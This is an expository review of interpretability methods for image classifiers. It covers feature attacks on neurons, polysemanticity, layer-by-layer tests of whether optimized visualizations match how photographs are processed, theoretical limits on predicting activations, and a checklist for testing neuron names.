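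An attack on only one photograph can miss a meaning. Consider a neuron that responds to dogs and to mazes, with the activation

a = max(0, d − 0.3) + max(0, m − 0.3)

where d measures how dog-like the picture is and m how maze-like. A photograph of a dog might have d = 0.6 and m = 0.1, which gives an activation of 0.3. Increasing d slightly raises the activation, but increasing m slightly has no effect because m is still below 0.3. The gradient therefore points only toward more dog, and the attack adds fur and snouts but no hedges. A photograph of a maze would give the opposite result.

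Barlow and Salient ImageNet choose their photographs within a class, so the resulting name may not fit the neuron's response to other classes. Using five photographs instead of one doesn't solve this if they all show dogs. A neuron can also respond to different things within a class. For example, *VisionLogic* (2025) found a ResNet feature that covers both the tail and the paws of a squirrel.

### How common such neurons are

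Estimates of how many neurons respond to unrelated concepts depend heavily on which activations a study counts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) looked only at the highest activations of 128 neurons in an image classifier and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) included weaker activations and arrived at about 85%. Weak activations add little to a class score, so the higher figure is less worrying than it seems, but it means that a name based on a neuron's top photographs often doesn't fit the photographs that activate it more weakly.

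Late layers matter most for feature attacks. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) found that most of the neurons it examined in one late layer were at least somewhat polysemantic. *PURE* (2024) split the example images for each neuron in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 into two groups, then used CLIP to measure how much more alike the images were within each group than before the split. The increase was large for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons, or very roughly one in six. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of *PURE*'s examples, including neuron 1929, which responds to lipstick and wild boars despite their having no obvious shared property, and neuron 696, which responds to hedge mazes and toy terriers.

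*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) scores the neurons of a standard ResNet-50 by how clearly their 50 most activating image patches fall into separate groups. Scores were higher in the last stage of the network than in the one before. The patches for one neuron split about 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage, while another neuron responded consistently to dog faces. The scores need some caution because one of their three parts compares the grouping with that of randomly rotated data. Rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so this comparison can't rule out chance.

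They also replaced the most activating patch in photographs for ten high-scoring neurons. A patch from the same group raised the activation, but a patch from the neuron's other group lowered it. The drop is surprising if each group activates the neuron by itself. Perhaps the surroundings matter too, in which case pasting foliage between columns isn't a fair test of whether the neuron responds to foliage.

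Larger networks may have a greater share of neurons without a single clear meaning. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studied neurons that have close counterparts in independently trained networks. In vision networks, the number of these shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones. GPT-5.4 judged from example images whether each neuron had a single meaning. As the networks grew, neurons with a single meaning became more common among the shared neurons and less common among the rest. Dravid and colleagues treat these judgments as a proxy, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a neuron has one meaning.

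The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. *CBM-Bench* (2026) evaluates classifiers designed to base their decisions on readable concepts. They all scored as polysemantic on a measure based on how much an AI model's descriptions of the example patches vary, but as largely single-meaning on one based on visual similarity. The second result agrees better with earlier user studies.

None of this gives a figure for the robust ResNet-50 that Barlow uses. Neurons can be polysemantic because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models, because the models drop some features entirely, but leaves open whether this makes real robust networks easier to interpret. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that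 adversarially trained networks represent more features when the task is simple and they have spare capacity, but fewer when the task is hard. ImageNet is a hard task for a ResNet-50, so the robust version may well have fewer overlapping features, but someone would have to measure this.

### Separating the meanings

The simplest remedy is to attack varied seeds, including photographs from several classes. *Feature Accentuation* shows that amplifying the same neuron in different photographs can bring out quite different forms of what it responds to. If the photographs form obvious groups, such as dogs and mazes, each group should have its own attack images and name.

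One can also split the neuron itself. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this by checking which neurons in the previous layer contribute when a neuron responds strongly. If dogs and mazes activate it through different earlier neurons, *DUNE* divides its incoming weights between two subunits, whose values always add up to the original neuron's value before any nonlinear step. On DINOv2, a score for how similar a unit's top images are rose from 36 to 65 after splitting. Attacking each subunit separately should prevent a dog photograph from hiding the maze response, but Bağcı and colleagues used the subunits to edit image captions and did not test feature attacks.

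### Cues without a location or a visible form

Singla and Feizi acknowledge that feature attacks and heatmaps are both poorly suited to cues such as gender and race. If a neuron responds more to women than to men, its heatmap might cover the face and hair for both. The attack might slightly alter the skin, hair and jaw, and most viewers would label the neuron "face". That label would be reasonable, but it would omit the difference in the neuron's response to women and men, which an auditor needs to know about.

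Other cues belong to the whole picture. One of Barlow's practitioners, for example, suspected that a professional look helped the network recognize water jugs. Lighting and sharpness affect every part of a photograph, so no region stands out, and if an attack improves the lighting, the change might look like a harmless side effect.

An engineer who suspects that a neuron responds to a gender cue can test this without relying on attack images. The test is to collect photographs of men and women with similar poses, clothing and backgrounds and compare the neuron's average activation for the two groups. A clear difference would be evidence of the cue even if no attack image shows it. This works only for cues that someone has already thought of, whereas feature attacks can reveal unexpected ones.

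### Odd colors and textures

Strong amplification often produces garish colors and fine textures that no photograph contains. Bladon and Bent found that such colors can add very little to the response. Their optimized face image reached a predicted response of 0.339 in grayscale and 0.343 in color, but the color version had a pink and teal tint and a fine texture over the face. They attribute the tint and texture to the three color channels, which gave the optimization more freedom to add patterns that raise the response without making the image more like a face.

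Viewers may mistake by-products of the amplification for the neuron's meaning. In the crowd study of Barlow, workers' descriptions included "psychedelic colors" for a neuron associated with great white sharks, "video game" for hermit crabs and "rainbow hued circle" for poles. Sharks and poles are not usually rainbow-colored, so these workers were probably describing something that the visualization had added. The colors may have come from the heatmaps, which workers also saw, rather than the feature attack. A heatmap's red spot with rings of other colors around it could be described as a rainbow-hued circle. Singla and colleagues did not ask workers which picture each description referred to.

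Attacking a different neuron, starting from the same photograph, helps to identify by-products of the attack. If both images have the same purple shimmer, the shimmer is weak evidence of what either neuron detects. Repeating the attack in grayscale is another check, except for neurons that may respond to color. Saving the image every few steps also helps, because a shape that appears early and keeps growing is easier to trust than a texture that appears only at the end.

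### The strongest image and the clearest one

The image with the highest activation may not be the most representative. Bladon and Bent ran their optimization from five random starts for each brain region, and the most face-like image did not have the highest predicted response. They recommend choosing representative images by looking at several runs.

Choosing images by eye is also risky because people tend to choose the image that matches what they expect. Bladon and Bent knew that the region responds to faces, and they replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face from any run. With an unknown neuron, the same habit could make a guess look like evidence. It is safer to show all the runs, or to decide how many to show before looking at them.

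### Checking an interpretation

The steps below combine these remedies, using a neuron that someone has named "wires" as the example.

1. Write the name as a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the neuron responds to thin dark lines on any background".
2. Attack several seeds, including strongly activating photographs from at least two classes and an image of noise or plain gray. Keep all the results. If different seeds bring out different patterns, the neuron may need more than one name.
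3. Look at photographs with moderate and weak activations. If many of the weak ones contain large, clear wires, the name is wrong or incomplete.
4. Put each original photograph's heatmap beside its attack image, with the activation before and after. Give most weight to patterns that were already present in the red regions.
5. Alter some photographs and measure the activation again. Paint out the wires in one copy and an equally large area of something else in another, then add wires to a photograph that has none.

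The last step is the most informative because it tests the claim on pictures that the attack did not produce. If painting out the wires lowers the activation from 2.0 to 0.4, and painting out an equal area of fur lowers it only to 1.9, the wires probably account for most of the response. If both edits lower it to about 0.4, the painted patches may be the cause, and the test needs repeating with a less conspicuous edit before anyone relies on the neuron's name.

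## Whether optimized images reflect how ordinary images are processed

Painting out the wires tests what a neuron responds to in photographs but doesn't test the attack image. A network could reach a high activation for an optimized image through different intermediate steps than it uses for photographs. The image would then be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs, even if it looks clear.

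### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check whether a network processes visualizations as it does photographs. If a network has units that respond to paws, both photographs of cats and a good visualization of the class "cat" should activate them. They ran photographs and visualizations through Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) and compared the activations in each layer.

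They measured the similarity of two images in a layer by Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and computes how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Even photographs of different classes can share features such as a blue sky, so Geirhos and colleagues rescaled the result:

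normalized similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between a class's visualizations and its photographs, s_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer s_same is 0.40, s_diff is 0.30 and s_vis is 0.32. Then s_vis is 0.02 above s_diff, while s_same is 0.10 above it, so the normalized similarity is 0.2.

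They visualized class scores because we know what each score should respond to, which we don't for hidden neurons. They made the images with the method of Olah and colleagues, which starts from noise. Comparing all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and compared only a fraction of the possible pairs.

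The normalized similarity stayed near 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, the activations for a visualization of a cat are no more similar to those for photographs of cats than the activations for photographs of airplanes or pizzas are. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures of correlation showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in simple features such as colors and edges, but the low similarity extended to layers thought to respond to more complex features.

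The rise in the last layers is only weak evidence in favor of the visualizations. The optimization raises a class score, which is a weighted sum of the final activations, so those activations have to become more typical of the class regardless of what happens in earlier layers. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) similarly reports that when an adversarial attack makes a classifier label a car as a tortoise, the intermediate layers still represent a car, and the probability of "tortoise" rises only in the last layers.

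Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the network treats all unfamiliar images differently, which could have explained the result. They used two other collections of photographs, one with new photographs of the ImageNet classes and one with only objects from outside those classes. In both, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than the visualizations were to photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, although the visualizations may be stranger to the network than any of these photographs.

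The check covers one network, ten classes and one way of making images. The rescaling also magnifies small differences in layers where s_same and s_diff are close. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the gap was below 0.01, but in a layer with a gap of 0.02, a difference of 0.01 would still cover half the rescaled range.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Geirhos and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient, because an image that passes can still mislead. In their example, all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds to the grass. A visualization that shows realistic cows on grass would pass because it would activate the network much as the photographs do, but the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows.

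An image that starts from a photograph passes even more easily. The unaltered photograph would pass without explaining anything. A photograph of a marmot with an invisible perturbation would probably pass in most layers too, since its intermediate activations would stay close to the original's. For a feature attack, the change in activations is therefore more informative. If the attack adds wires, activations in the earlier layers should change in the way that distinguishes photographs with wires from those without.

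In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), the experimenters amplified a concept in photographs that contained it and fitted a line to the resulting changes in activations at the concept's location. They then compared the line's direction with the direction they had estimated for the concept. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for about 90% of the directions. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, which is much smaller than the typical angle between two random directions in a space of hundreds of activations. However, the experimenters used this agreement to validate the estimated directions, so they assumed that amplification brings out the right concept.

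Another way to test an optimized result is to switch off parts of the network, as Zhang and McMillan (2025) did for heatmaps in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. A common way to score a heatmap is to start from a blank picture, restore the photograph's pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, and record the class probability along the way. Zhang and McMillan optimized heatmaps directly for this score. These heatmaps scored highest of all, but the partly restored pictures produced activations unlike those for the original photograph.

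To find the grids that supported the original prediction, they then repeatedly switched off the grid whose removal lowered the class probability most, until the probability fell below half its original value. With these grids switched off, the optimized heatmaps for convolutional networks still kept roughly 80% of their score. The high scores therefore came largely from other parts of the network.

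The same test would work for a feature attack. An engineer could switch off the grids in an earlier layer that contribute most to the neuron's activation for the photograph, then run the attack image through the network. If the activation stayed high, the attack image would be activating the neuron through other grids.

### Accentuated photographs

*Feature Accentuation* reports a much better result on a version of the check by Geirhos and colleagues. The experimenters amplified the score of the correct class in each of 1,751 correctly labeled photographs from 50 random ImageNet classes, again in Inception-V1. They compared each accentuated image with the other photographs of its class, leaving out the photograph it was made from because the two would naturally be similar. On average, the accentuated images were more similar to these photographs than the photographs were to each other, so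 the paper calls them "super-natural".

This result depends on the penalty for moving away from the photograph in an early layer. The experimenters tried five values of the penalty's strength, λ, from 0 to 10. Without the penalty, the images drifted toward the behavior of ordinary visualizations, so starting from a photograph isn't enough in a standard network. With a strong penalty, the images did very well in the early layers but less well in the later ones. A moderate penalty gave the best balance.

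A large enough λ almost guarantees that an image passes, because the network computes all later layers from the layer where the penalty applies. If the activations there matched the photograph's exactly, they would match in every later layer too. But an image that matches this closely has hardly changed and explains nothing. A moderate λ limits how much the activations change, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining change shows what the network responds to.

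The "super-natural" score also has a simple possible explanation. Suppose that the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part c, which the whole class shares, and a part e, which is particular to the photograph. If the two parts are unrelated and vary equally, two photographs of the class have a correlation of 0.5. Amplifying the class might double the shared part, giving 2c + e. The correlation of this image with another photograph is

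2 / √(5 × 2) ≈ 0.63

The amplified image is more typical of the class than any photograph, so it correlates better with the photographs than they do with each other.

*Feature Accentuation* reports that images with a high similarity to their class don't necessarily follow the path of their own seed image, and that they use paths that occur in other photographs. This is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to explain the response to one particular photograph. The experiment also amplified only the correct class, so it doesn't show how the network processes an iguana with school bus features, or a photograph altered to amplify a single hidden neuron. The paper warns that realistic images are not automatically good explanations.

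### Feature attacks in robust networks

Nobody appears to have published this check for feature attacks in an adversarially trained network. Geirhos and colleagues made visualizations for a robust ResNet-50 for a different experiment, and noticed that photographs and visualizations produced more similar activations in it than in a standard network. For some units, a photograph even produced a slightly higher activation than the visualization. Optimized images thus seem less extreme in robust networks, but two images can produce the same final activation and still differ in every earlier layer.

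There is some reason to expect robust networks to do better. When Engstrom and colleagues changed one photograph so that its penultimate-layer activations in a robust network matched those of another, the visible content came to match as well. However, they tested only that layer, near the end of the network.

Experiments on monkeys provide indirect evidence. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons* compares a standard and a robust ResNet-50 as models of the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in object recognition. The two networks predicted the brain cells' responses to natural images almost equally well, but their accentuated images differed greatly in how well they controlled those responses. The robust network presumably did better, given the findings that Reznik and colleagues cite. A monkey's brain is unlikely to share a network's accidental sensitivities,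 so an image that affects both as intended probably contains a real visual pattern. However, the experiments don't provide evidence about the network's intermediate layers.

This check would be easy to run. For a neuron in Barlow's network, the feature attack image could be scored on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs that strongly activate the neuron and 0 is the similarity between strongly and weakly activating photographs. The unaltered seed image should be scored too, to show how much of the similarity was there before the attack.

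### Two neurons with the same extremes

Geirhos and colleagues also studied mathematically whether someone can use a neuron's most and least activating images to predict its activation f(x) on another image x. They assumed that the person knows the highest activation, f_max, the lowest, f_min, and an image that produces each.

Someone predicting a neuron's activation from its extremes can always guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For every network function and every prediction method, there is another network function with the same extremes for which the prediction is off by at least half the range on some image.

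Two simple curves show why. Let x be the clarity of the wires in a picture, from 0 for no wires to 1 for perfectly clear ones. Neuron A responds weakly until the wires are fairly clear, and neuron B responds strongly even to faint wires:

f_A(x) = 0.2x + 1.6 max(0, x − 0.5)

f_B(x) = 1.8x − 1.6 max(0, x − 0.5)

| Clarity of the wires | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
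| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so their most activating images are identical. But at a clarity of 0.5, one activation is near the bottom of the range and the other is near the top. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.4 for both neurons, and any other guess is worse for one of them. Making the flat parts of the curves flatter can bring this error arbitrarily close to 0.5. A tiny network can compute either curve, because max(0, x − 0.5) uses the standard operation of replacing negative values with zero.

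Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis for functions about which more is known. The table gives the main cases.

| What is known about the function | Can one predict its values, at least approximately? | Can one tell whether a value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It always rises or always falls as the inputs increase | No | No |
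| It is convex (curves only upward) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A "no" in the table means that a correct prediction can't be guaranteed, not that every prediction fails. Extra knowledge can also reduce the error without changing the answer to "yes". If the function is known to be convex, for example, the proven unavoidable error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

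### How much this limits feature attacks

These worst-case results measure the largest error over all possible images, including static that no camera would produce. They do not show how often training leads to functions that are hard to predict. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, but point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn.

Borowski and colleagues' participants predicted activations from optimized images well above chance, which is better than the theorems might suggest. Geirhos and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the theorems, because a person's way of reading the images may happen to suit the neurons tested. For every neuron it suits, there is a possible neuron it doesn't suit, and nobody can currently tell in advance which kind a given neuron is. The experiments suggest that trained networks have more of the suitable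 kind, at least when the photographs activate the neuron either strongly or hardly at all.

A feature attack also provides more than the two extremes, since it starts from a real photograph with a known activation. For a photograph with wires at a clarity of 0.5, the starting activation is 0.10 for neuron A and 0.90 for neuron B, so printing this value beside the image distinguishes the two neurons. Attacks on several photographs provide several known activations. Geirhos and colleagues correctly reply that their results extend to sets of five or ten highly activating images, because two functions can agree on all of these and differ on nearby images. Photographs with moderate and weak activations would still rule out many of the alternative functions.

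The early steps of an attack are informative too. Consider two neurons that respond to an image of two pixels with brightness a and b:

first neuron: 0.9a + 0.1(1 − b)

second neuron: 0.1a + 0.9(1 − b)

A long attack on either neuron ends with pixel a white and pixel b black. But if both pixels start out gray, the first few steps for the first neuron brighten pixel a nine times as much as they darken pixel b. For the second neuron, they darken pixel b nine times as much as they brighten pixel a. The difference between the neurons is therefore visible in the intermediate images but not in the final one.

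Geirhos and colleagues have some evidence from 84 units of Inception-V1 that the early steps matter. They started from each unit's 20 most activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. People had tended to find a unit's visualizations easier to use when the gradient turned less in the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36). The straightness of the whole path had almost no correlation with ease of use (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, and they looked at many path lengths, which makes a chance finding more likely.

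Knowing that a function changes slowly is the most relevant case for robust networks. If an activation can change by at most L per unit of distance, then

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ L ‖x − x₀‖

For the curves above, the extremes are a distance of 1 apart. If L is 1.2, knowing the extremes is enough to tell which one the activation is nearer to, unless the clarity is between about 0.42 and 0.58. If L is 10, it is enough only when the clarity is within 0.05 of either end of its range.

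Adversarial training encourages this kind of slow change, but only near the training photographs. Suppose the neuron's activation on a photograph is 2.0 and L is 0.1. Its activation on any image at a distance of 3, the training radius, must then be between 1.7 and 2.3. At a distance of 100, which a feature attack can easily reach, the activation can be anywhere from 0 to 12, a range too wide to be of much use. Even close to a photograph, the training doesn't guarantee any particular L, because it penalizes errors in the predicted label rather than changes in a single neuron's activation.

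Studies of robust networks show that robustness helps but has limits. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses networks to predict the responses of brain regions to images. An imperceptible change to an image can greatly alter the predictions of less robust networks, while those of more robust networks change more smoothly. But *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* reports that even in a robust ResNet-50, an optimization could silence a class unit without moving very far from a photograph that strongly activated it. It could also move far from the photograph and keep the activation the same. The test covered 12 units with ten photographs each.

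### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. If an attack strengthens the wires in front of a cougar, this is a good reason to suspect the neuron responds to wires. Using the same image as proof would be circular, because the idea came from that image. Confirmation requires separate evidence, such as how the neuron responds when the wires are painted out. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend always looking at real photographs alongside the visualizations.

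A network's developer can also alter its optimized images while barely changing how the network normally behaves, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on these images.

They see two ways to make visualizations more reliable: building networks whose behavior is more predictable, or giving up the search for the most activating image. Newer methods have mostly taken the second approach. Zhou and colleagues support it with a statistical argument that the most probable point of a distribution can be very unlike a typical sample. For example, suppose an image's 150,528 values vary independently around gray with a standard deviation of 0.2. The most probable image is then uniform gray, but nearly every sample is about 78 units away from it (0.2 × √150,528). An image that maximizes an activation can be just as unrepresentative of the images that normally activate the neuron.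 Their method, EnergyDPS, therefore doesn't look for the maximum.

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, instead optimizes images to match the activations of real ones in several layers. This should help its images pass a check that compares activations, but a good score would partly reflect what the method optimizes for, as with the penalty in accentuation. Zhang and McMillan's heatmaps show how misleading a score can become when a method optimizes for it directly. Switching off the units that the network relies on for real photographs would be a more independent test of both VITAL and accentuation.
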